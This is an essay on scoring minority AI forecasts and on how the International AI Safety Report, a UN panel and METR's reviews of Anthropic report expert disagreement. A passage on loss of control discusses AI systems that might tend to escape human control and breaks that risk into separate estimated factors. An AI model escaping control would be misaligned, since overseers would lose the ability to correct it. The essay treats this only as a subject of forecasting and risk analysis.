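A panel that keeps its members' separate estimates can check later who was right, at least on questions that resolve soon. Several groups have made dated, numerical forecasts about AI since 2022, and enough of the outcomes are now known to check how accurate the forecasters far from the majority were.

Checking how often minority forecasts were right can easily mislead, because after any surprise, somebody turns out to have predicted it. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them gets all five right, but that person's sixth answer is no more likely to be right than anyone else's. A fair test uses only forecasts recorded in advance. It also has to include outliers who expected very slow progress as well as very fast progress, and count their misses as well as their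 hits.

The stated probabilities matter too. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one panel member gives each of ten events a 50% chance, the others give each 10%, and one happens. The outlier looks more accurate on that event, scoring 0.25 against the others' 0.81, but does worse over all ten, averaging 0.25 against their 0.09.

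### What one surprise is worth

A single hit can still be good evidence. Take a panel on which a minority gives an event a 30% chance and the majority gives it 5%. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the minority understands the subject better, so the minority's forecast gets 20% of the weight. If the event happens, Bayes' rule raises that weight to

(0.2 × 0.30) ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 60%

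If the event doesn't happen, the minority's weight falls only to 0.14 ÷ 0.90, or about 16%. The reader gave the event only a 10% chance, so misses should be nine times as common as hits. The gains and losses therefore cancel out on average, so the updating doesn't favour the minority.

The reader's next forecast should also change. If the two sides again give estimates of 30% and 5% for a similar event, the weighted average is now 20%, up from 10% the first time.

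A second hit would raise the minority's weight to 90%, while about six straight misses after the first hit would bring it back to 20%. But these figures assume that the events are independent, which is seldom true in AI progress.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts on other subjects) and specialists in threats to humanity. They explained their forecasts to one another and could revise them.

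*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known. Four were about AI. Three of those were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

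| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both thought all four outcomes unlikely, and anyone who considered the Olympiad gold medal more likely than not was in a minority. But the specialists' estimates were closer for every outcome. They gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent. If all four resulted from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4.

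The specialists' advantage didn't extend to every subject. On all the settled questions together, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. The specialists' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the specialists had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Always siding with the group that expected faster progress would have worked well for AI but not for hydrogen.

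Most individual forecasts that differed from the group's were not more accurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The institute notes that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

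### A panel that answers every month

The tournament collected one set of forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues have put new questions to the same 339 experts about once a month since June 2025, through the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). They plan to continue for at least three years. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

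Each survey has five or six questions, and the rules for deciding the answers are fixed in advance. When a question asks for a quantity, members usually give three figures, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and there are prizes for accuracy and for good rationales. The forecasts have dates and members can't quietly drop the ones that failed, so the surveys come close to a fair test of minority forecasts.

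Who agrees to take part in a panel affects which views are in the minority. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.

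The median forecasts suggest steady progress. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The prize covers seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time.

The experts' forecasts were far apart. On working hours, a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. On the mathematical prize, a quarter put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

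*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one of the remaining problems in September 2026, fourteen years before the 2040 deadline. This is only limited evidence in favor of the confident quarter's forecasts. A member who gave the event an 81% chance considered it 2.7 times as likely as one who gave it 30%, so the result would raise a weight of 20% on the first member's forecast to about 40%. Both forecasts covered the whole period to 2040, so neither gets credit for how early the solution came. Forecasts with a deadline of 2027 would better distinguish members who expected a solution soon from those who expected one eventually.

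LEAP asked its expert panel what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress (slow, moderate or rapid) in 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, one of LEAP's best-known figures, and the institute reported it as the chance the average expert gave to that scenario by 2030. But a member who was certain that 23 experts in 100 would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%, while giving no chance at all to a majority choosing it. The figure therefore can't show how many experts hold the minority view that progress will be rapid.

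### FrontierMath and the 23%

The clearest test of a LEAP minority so far is FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI divides the problems into a base set (Tiers 1 to 3) and a small set of exceptionally hard problems (Tier 4).

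In LEAP's first survey, the median expert expected the best AI score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Todd. Respondents were forecasting the highest score any model would have achieved, which can't go down, so the 75% forecast is already too low.

A minority of the experts had expected something like this. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% gave a central forecast of at least 90% on Tiers 1 to 3 by 2030, which the median alone would not have shown.

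Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median is too low half the time, so a median that turns out too low isn't necessarily a mistake. An outcome above a member's 75th percentile is a better sign of error, because it should happen on only a quarter of questions if the member is well calibrated. LEAP collects the forecasts needed to check this.

Errors in FrontierMath also complicate the comparison. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed another five. If all 128 had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system could have scored only 57% on the old version. Many of the errors were probably less serious, but an expert who said 75% in 2025 may have been allowing for some of them. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had considered an error rate of 10% a conservative assumption.

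The 94% score from September 2026 appears to cover the same tiers as the forecasts. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that one model had scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 three months earlier, which is consistent with 94%. But the September score almost certainly comes from the corrected problems, while the forecasters had the old ones in mind. The correction can't explain all of the surprise, since scores had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025.

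The forecasts of Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined LEAP in August 2025, show how limited the minority's success was. Todd forecast that AI would score 97% on the test by 2030, well inside the most optimistic quarter, but only 32% by the end of 2026. AI passed 32% a year early. The optimistic experts were right that AI would come close to mastering the test by 2030, but that doesn't show that any of them expected it in 2026.

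Whether a forecast counts as a minority view also depends on the group it is compared with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate group of forecasters, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was high by LEAP's standards, but it was below this group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

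That group did well without relying on its outliers. Its median forecasts were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use. The only large miss was on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 62% and the best system scored 82%.

### Who was too slow

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

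| Question | Most forecasters | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Well below 23% by end of 2026 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
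| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |

Superforecasters also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd's central forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI in general, gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this sort, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

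Schmidt deserves credit for that forecast, but Todd picked it out after the result was known. The coin-tossing example applies here, and we would need all of Schmidt's forecasts to assess Schmidt's judgement fairly. Todd's own record is better evidence in this respect because it includes the misses. But it is still one person's selection of questions, and most of them depend on the pace of AI progress since 2024.

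### Forecasts that were too fast

Prominent forecasts of fast progress look much worse in other tallies. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that tracks a dozen well-known predictions, had graded five by August 2026. Only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. AI did not write 90% of all code by the date Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given, and Elon Musk wrongly predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site also marks as wrong Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

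The ledger contains the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about minority forecasts in general. Counting only hits and misses also treats a forecast that came true a few months late the same as one that was completely wrong.

The fourth miss was a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of the mistake. Computers did learn to read scans, and American regulators have approved about a hundred systems that do it, but cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans. Hinton had also assumed that radiologists only read scans, based on a former student who disliked people and had chosen a job with as little contact as possible.

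Hinton was thus much closer on the technology than on the profession. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes Altman making a similar point about the industry, that it was "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Altman has an interest in people believing both claims, but Todd's scoring supports them. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and the minority who forecast upheaval were wrong.

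*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, falls between these cases. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%. At that rate, a year's progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario was too fast overall, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

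Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade of 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, but they preferred the method that gave their own scenario a lower grade. Even at 65%, *AI 2027* was a better guide to the speed of technical progress than a panel median that AI beat by more than three years.

### Spotting a good minority in advance

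Minority forecasts would be more useful if readers could tell the good ones from the bad in advance. Past accuracy, which Cooke's weights rely on, is the obvious clue, but so far a good short-term record does little to settle who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried about the year 2100.

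LEAP could provide better evidence, because its members will build up track records over several years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the Forecasting Research Institute repeated an earlier question, on AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeated questions can show whether members whose short-term forecasts were too low have changed their long-term ones.

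Effort isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. LEAP's superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts, and 47% of their rationales exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. Yet they expected slightly less AI progress than the experts, and so were less accurate on the questions Todd reviewed.

The content of a rationale can be more revealing. Hinton's forecast depended on a claim about what radiologists do at work, which anyone could have checked in 2016 by asking a few of them. An organiser can check any outlying forecast in a similar way, by listing the steps in its argument and checking those that can already be tested.

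Todd identifies two mistakes of this kind in the forecasts from early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd chose numbers about halfway between the older and newer trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly steady proportional growth raises a benchmark score. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, someone who adds two points at each of the next four steps will expect 12%, while someone who doubles the score each time will expect 64%. The second forecast would look extreme on most panels. A facilitator could find out why the two members disagreed by asking how each had extended the trend, but this wouldn't show which of them was right, because doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%.

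### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy propose asking each person for their own answer and for the share of the others they expect to give each answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, without needing anyone's track record or reading their reasons. The idea is that people with rare but good information know that most others lack it, so they expect to be outvoted.

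A hypothetical panel of 100 people has to say whether AI will pass a certain test next year. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that it will. Evidence that AI will pass then reaches 30% of the members if it really is going to pass, and 5% if it isn't. All the members know these rates.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of updating. A member who has seen the evidence now puts the chance at 60% and answers yes, while one who hasn't puts it at 16% and answers no. Members who answer yes expect 20% of the panel to answer yes (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%), and those who answer no expect about 9% to do so.

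| | If AI will pass | If AI won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Members who say yes | 30% | 5% |
| Average prediction of that share | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| Majority's answer | No | No |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

The majority says no whether or not AI is going to pass, so the organiser learns nothing from its answer. But when AI is going to pass, yes answers are more than twice as common as the members predicted, and the method picks out the correct minority. With 100 members, the method would be right about 99% of the time.

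The method works much less well on a small panel. With five members, a single yes is 20% of the answers, which is already more than the members predicted. If AI isn't going to pass, there is a 23% chance that at least one member has come across misleading evidence. Overall, the method would be right 79% of the time, compared with 83% for a simple majority vote. A panel the size of the hypothetical one, where a lone member estimated 60%, should therefore not use it.

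The method also relies on members knowing how unusual their view is. If the 30 members who say "yes" believe that 80% of the panel agrees with them, the average prediction rises to just over 30%. "Yes" is then no longer surprisingly popular, and the method returns the wrong answer. The method can also favor a minority that is mistaken, because 30 members who share a wrong theory and know that few others accept it would give the same answers as 30 well-informed ones.

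Later work, including *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), uses people's predictions of one another's answers in fuller statistical models. These models still depend on someone on the panel having information about the answer. A panelist could plausibly have it for next year's benchmark scores, since employees of AI companies see results before anyone else. For events decades away, the decisive evidence may not exist yet.

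Published surveys also weaken the method, because experts who have read their colleagues' estimates can predict the panel's answers fairly accurately, so the results are seldom surprising. If more experts than expected do say that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, the reason may simply be that many of them had kept their worries to themselves.

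## How the main AI assessments report disagreement

A method like the surprisingly popular answer requires each member's separate reply, but few of the officials who make decisions about AI see those replies. These officials usually read a joint assessment, a report on the state of the evidence issued in the name of many experts or several bodies. Its writers choose how to present disagreement, and that choice determines what readers can learn about the minority.

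### Who can object to the International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the report discusses.

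Any of these people could object, but only the writers and the chair could change the text. They adopted comments "where appropriate", and the national nominees gave "technical feedback only". This protects the report from governments or companies that want softer wording. But a reviewer with a serious objection depends on the writers to print it, and the published account of the process mentions no minority reports or list of rejected comments. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction that "contributors differ on some points", but don't say there which points or contributors.

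The report lists 29 countries with a nominee on the advisory panel. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is not among them. A government without a nominee can't object through the panel, and readers can't tell from its absence whether it disagrees with the findings.

The choice of topics can also hide disagreement. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. For 2026, the team narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced AI systems, partly to avoid duplicating work by the United Nations. The new edition therefore leaves out the argument that biased software does more harm than runaway AI, even though that argument affects which risks should get attention first. But the new edition also has scenarios and numerical forecasts, which make some uncertainty easier to see.

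### Two camps on loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider them implausible because they expect that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

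This passage helps explain why experts disagree, because it names questions that researchers can study. It gives much less information about how many experts hold each view or how far apart they are. "Some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or most of it. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the opposing view, but they chose the works, so the counts don't measure how common each view is.

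"Plausible" has no fixed meaning either. The key points at the start of the section describe the more worried experts as those who think loss-of-control scenarios are likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity". An expert who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could accept that description and still call extinction implausible, and so could count as worried in one passage and unworried in another.

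Numbers would make the explanation of the split far more useful. Let c be the chance that AI systems become capable of escaping control, h the chance that capable systems would tend to do so, and d the chance that people deploy such systems where they could succeed. The overall probability is

p = c × h × d

Suppose one expert estimates these at 5%, 80% and 50%, and another at 80%, 5% and 50%. Both experts' overall estimates are 2%, so a list of overall estimates would show no disagreement. If AI systems then became fully capable of escaping control, the first expert's estimate would rise to 40% and the second's to 2.5%. The writing team could have asked its contributors for these three numbers and printed the median and range of each.

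The executive summary, which more people probably read than the section itself, leaves out the disagreement. Bengio and colleagues write there that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. They don't mention the experts who think extinction is plausible or those who think the necessary capabilities will never arrive. They could have given both views in one sentence, as they do in the same summary for economists' disagreement about AI's effect on jobs.

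### Four scenarios for 2030

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, developed with the OECD. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 will do tasks that take people hours quickly but unreliably. If it slows, they will be useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, they will complete many professional tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, they will match or surpass people at cognitive work in general.

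Each scenario comes with an account of what would have to happen first and a historical comparison. For example, the stalled scenario would follow from limits on computing power or a large fall in investment. Bengio and colleagues compare it with the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. They compare the fastest scenario with DNA sequencing, where new methods sped up progress.

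This form represents minority views well in one respect. An expert who expects progress to stop and one who expects machines to overtake people will both find their views described at similar length, along with the conditions they depend on, rather than averaged into a moderate forecast that neither holds. Readers can also check the pathways against the news, and someone whose plan works in all four scenarios doesn't need to know which is most likely.

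The lack of probabilities is a serious problem for most other plans. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little expert consensus on which is most likely. Readers may take this to mean that each has a one-in-four chance, although nothing in the text supports that. A scenario that 2% of experts expect would look the same as one that 60% expect. Bengio and colleagues could have asked contributors to divide 100 points among the four scenarios and printed the individual answers.

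Bengio and colleagues also list gaps in the evidence, including how far AI can speed up its own development. Research funders can use these lists to decide what to study. But, as with the Singapore Consensus, readers can infer little about what experts believe now from their agreement on what to research.

### Group medians of 20% and 8%

Bengio and colleagues do give numbers on whether AI will speed up AI research. They cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that two years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did, which is three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

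The two medians show that the groups differ and roughly by how much, but not how many people answered, how much the groups overlapped, or whether either contained a cluster of people near 90%.

Bengio and colleagues add a more revealing figure. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. This presumably refers to the superforecasters, since 18% would be a fall for the AI forecasting experts. If q is the chance they gave to AI systems reaching that level, and r the chance they gave to a threefold speed-up without such systems, then

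0.08 = 0.18q + r(1 − q)

Since r can't be negative, q is at most about 44%. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore low partly because they doubted that AI would do month-long research so well, and partly because they doubted that this would be enough for a threefold speed-up. The calculation is rough because it treats the group as one person, while medians on different questions may come from different people.

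The executive summary gives neither median. It describes slower progress, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all as "plausible", so a reader can't tell whether the experts put dramatic acceleration at 8%, 20% or 80%.

The writers also left out minority views when they cited a survey. Bengio and colleagues report that experts "forecast a 50% chance" that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. That was the median forecast of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, but the wording suggests that the experts agreed on it. It also leaves out the 23% who expected a score of at least 90%, whom the joint assessment could have included by adding a clause.

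### Forty members and a broad consensus

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

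The panel had full discretion over what to include. In the disclaimer, it calls the content a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

This disclaimer is honest, and it lets people sign a long report without pretending to agree with all of it, but it doesn't show which points are in dispute. Suppose a report has 50 findings and each of the 40 members rejects two, for 80 rejections in total. If the rejections are spread evenly, at least 38 members support every finding. If they all fall on the same four findings, half the panel rejects each of those four, so none of them has majority support. The disclaimer would fit either case. Printing the number of objectors beside each finding would distinguish the two cases without naming anyone.

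The disclaimer therefore falls short of Beatty and Moore's "deliberative acceptance", which also requires the group to report accurately how far its members agree.

The executive summary doesn't set out opposing expert views on any topic. The panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. People who put the chance of disaster at one in a million and people who put it at one in two can both accept these statements. On jobs, the panel writes that AI can create new kinds of work if countries invest in skills and institutions, and risks displacing workers if they don't. Governments can learn from this what they can influence, but not whether economists disagree about how many jobs AI will replace under the same policies.

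A range that looks narrow can also hide a large difference. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Suppose AI could finish half-hour tasks at the end of 2025. If the length doubles every seven months, it will reach about 190 hours by the end of 2030, a little over a month of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

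The panel had little time. At the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) on 1 July, the Secretary-General said that he had announced its formation only a few months earlier. The panel plans to update the report during the year, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so it could still do more to fulfil the part of its mandate that concerns disagreement.

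The Secretary-General also defended the panel as "fully independent". Its members don't represent governments, but the panel is not independent of the other main assessment, the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both, and two more panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. The panel also uses the report's idea of an "evidence dilemma". Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

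### A separate opinion on a company's report

An outside group can also publish its own opinion alongside the assessment it disagrees with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this with Anthropic's risk reports on its own models.

One danger is that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can check the results in time. Anthropic has set a threshold for this. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point where the company's AI makes two years' progress possible in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

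In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public white paper on Iraq similarly left out doubts that appeared in the non-public version.

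In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. They disagree about the early-warning threshold, which they think those models may plausibly have crossed. The review specifies the disagreement more precisely than the International AI Safety Report does with "some experts" or the UN panel does with its disclaimer.

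"Not yet" gives readers little information when an estimate is close to a threshold, as a later figure shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has roughly a 40% chance of being above two. The estimate includes models newer than those in the August report. Its interval doesn't cover every source of error, and Brinsa notes that other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

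### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

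Because of the redactions, readers can see METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it. For example, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in the rate of progress. On that estimate, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of 1.8 if the overall rate has doubled, and by a factor of 2.6 if it has tripled, which METR said would not have surprised it. Whether AI alone has more than doubled the rate therefore depends heavily on the 80% figure, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for it.

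Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if faster progress is dangerous. But Anthropic would have a commercial reason to remove the same material, so readers can't tell how much of it was dangerous to publish. A second independent reviewer could read the evidence that was removed and report only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

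A company's formal rights over a review don't predict how much it will remove. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of another section of the August report, or redact anything in it, but did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In November, it could redact only non-public information, but it redacted a great deal. The October reviewers had worked from the risk report alone, whereas the November team had seen unreleased benchmark scores and training data. Reviewers who see more confidential information can form a better opinion, but they may have to publish less of the evidence for it.

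An earlier METR review suggests how to make a dissent more informative. METR (2026) published both its original opinion on part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, written in anticipation of changes by Anthropic. Both include an appendix on how the two versions differ. Readers can therefore see the original objection and what remained of it after the company had responded, which most expert panels don't offer for their minority estimates.

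The group behind a separate opinion can also be divided. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions internal disagreements without saying who disagreed. METR also said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. That range describes the team's uncertainty and may not match individual members' estimates.

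### Estimates with names

METR's review called crossing the threshold by mid-July "plausible". In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra was writing months after the review and had newer evidence, so the two views may be consistent. Because Cotra's statement is attributed and dated, readers can compare it with the review and with Cotra's later statements.

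Some small forecasting groups routinely publish each member's estimate. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, gives its authors' estimates separately, so readers can see who expects the fastest progress and who the slowest. Separate estimates also show whether a group is converging, which the mean alone cannot show. Suppose three authors put the chance of some milestone at 10%, 20% and 60%, for a mean of 30%, and the mean rises to 40% in the next update. The two cautious authors might have moved towards the third, giving 20%, 40% and 60%, or the third might have moved further away, giving 10%, 20% and 90%.

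Names also let readers look up each author's past forecasts. But a few colleagues who chose to work together may think about AI in the same way, so even their lowest estimate could be high compared with estimates from the wider field. As with signed dissents, some company employees would also need anonymity. A large assessment could instead publish each contributor's estimates under a permanent code number, so that readers could follow each contributor from one edition to the next without knowing who it was.

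The table sets out what a reader can learn about a minority view from each form.

| Form | Example | How many hold the view | How far it is from the rest | Reasons for it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps described in words | Loss of control (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No | In outline | Only through the works cited |
| Scenarios without probabilities | AI in 2030 (Bengio and colleagues) | No | No | As conditions for each scenario | No |
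| Medians by group | Faster AI research (Bengio and colleagues) | No | Only the gap between the groups' medians | One condition that raised the estimates | Only the type of expert |
| General disclaimer | Preliminary report (United Nations) | No | No | No | No, although all 40 members are named |
| Separate opinion | Review of Anthropic's August report (METR) | One organisation, with an uncounted minority inside it | Yes | Yes, apart from what Anthropic redacted | Yes |
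| Estimates by author | AI Futures Project | Yes, within a small group | Yes | If the authors give them | Yes |

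## What readers do with reported disagreement

Publishing a minority estimate achieves little if readers ignore or misread it, or if it makes them distrust the whole report. People who favour publishing disagreement expect readers to make better decisions when they can see the separate estimates and the reasons for them. Opponents worry that it will confuse readers and create false balance. Psychologists have tested parts of this dispute, but mostly on members of the public and mostly by asking whether people trust what they read.

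### Art experts who disagree

Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery. Pairs of experts had each examined 20 artworks to see how many were genuine. In a typical version, one pair agreed that 10 were genuine, another agreed only that the number was between 8 and 12, and in a third, one expert counted 8 and the other 12. Participants compared two pairs at a time and chose which to hire in future.

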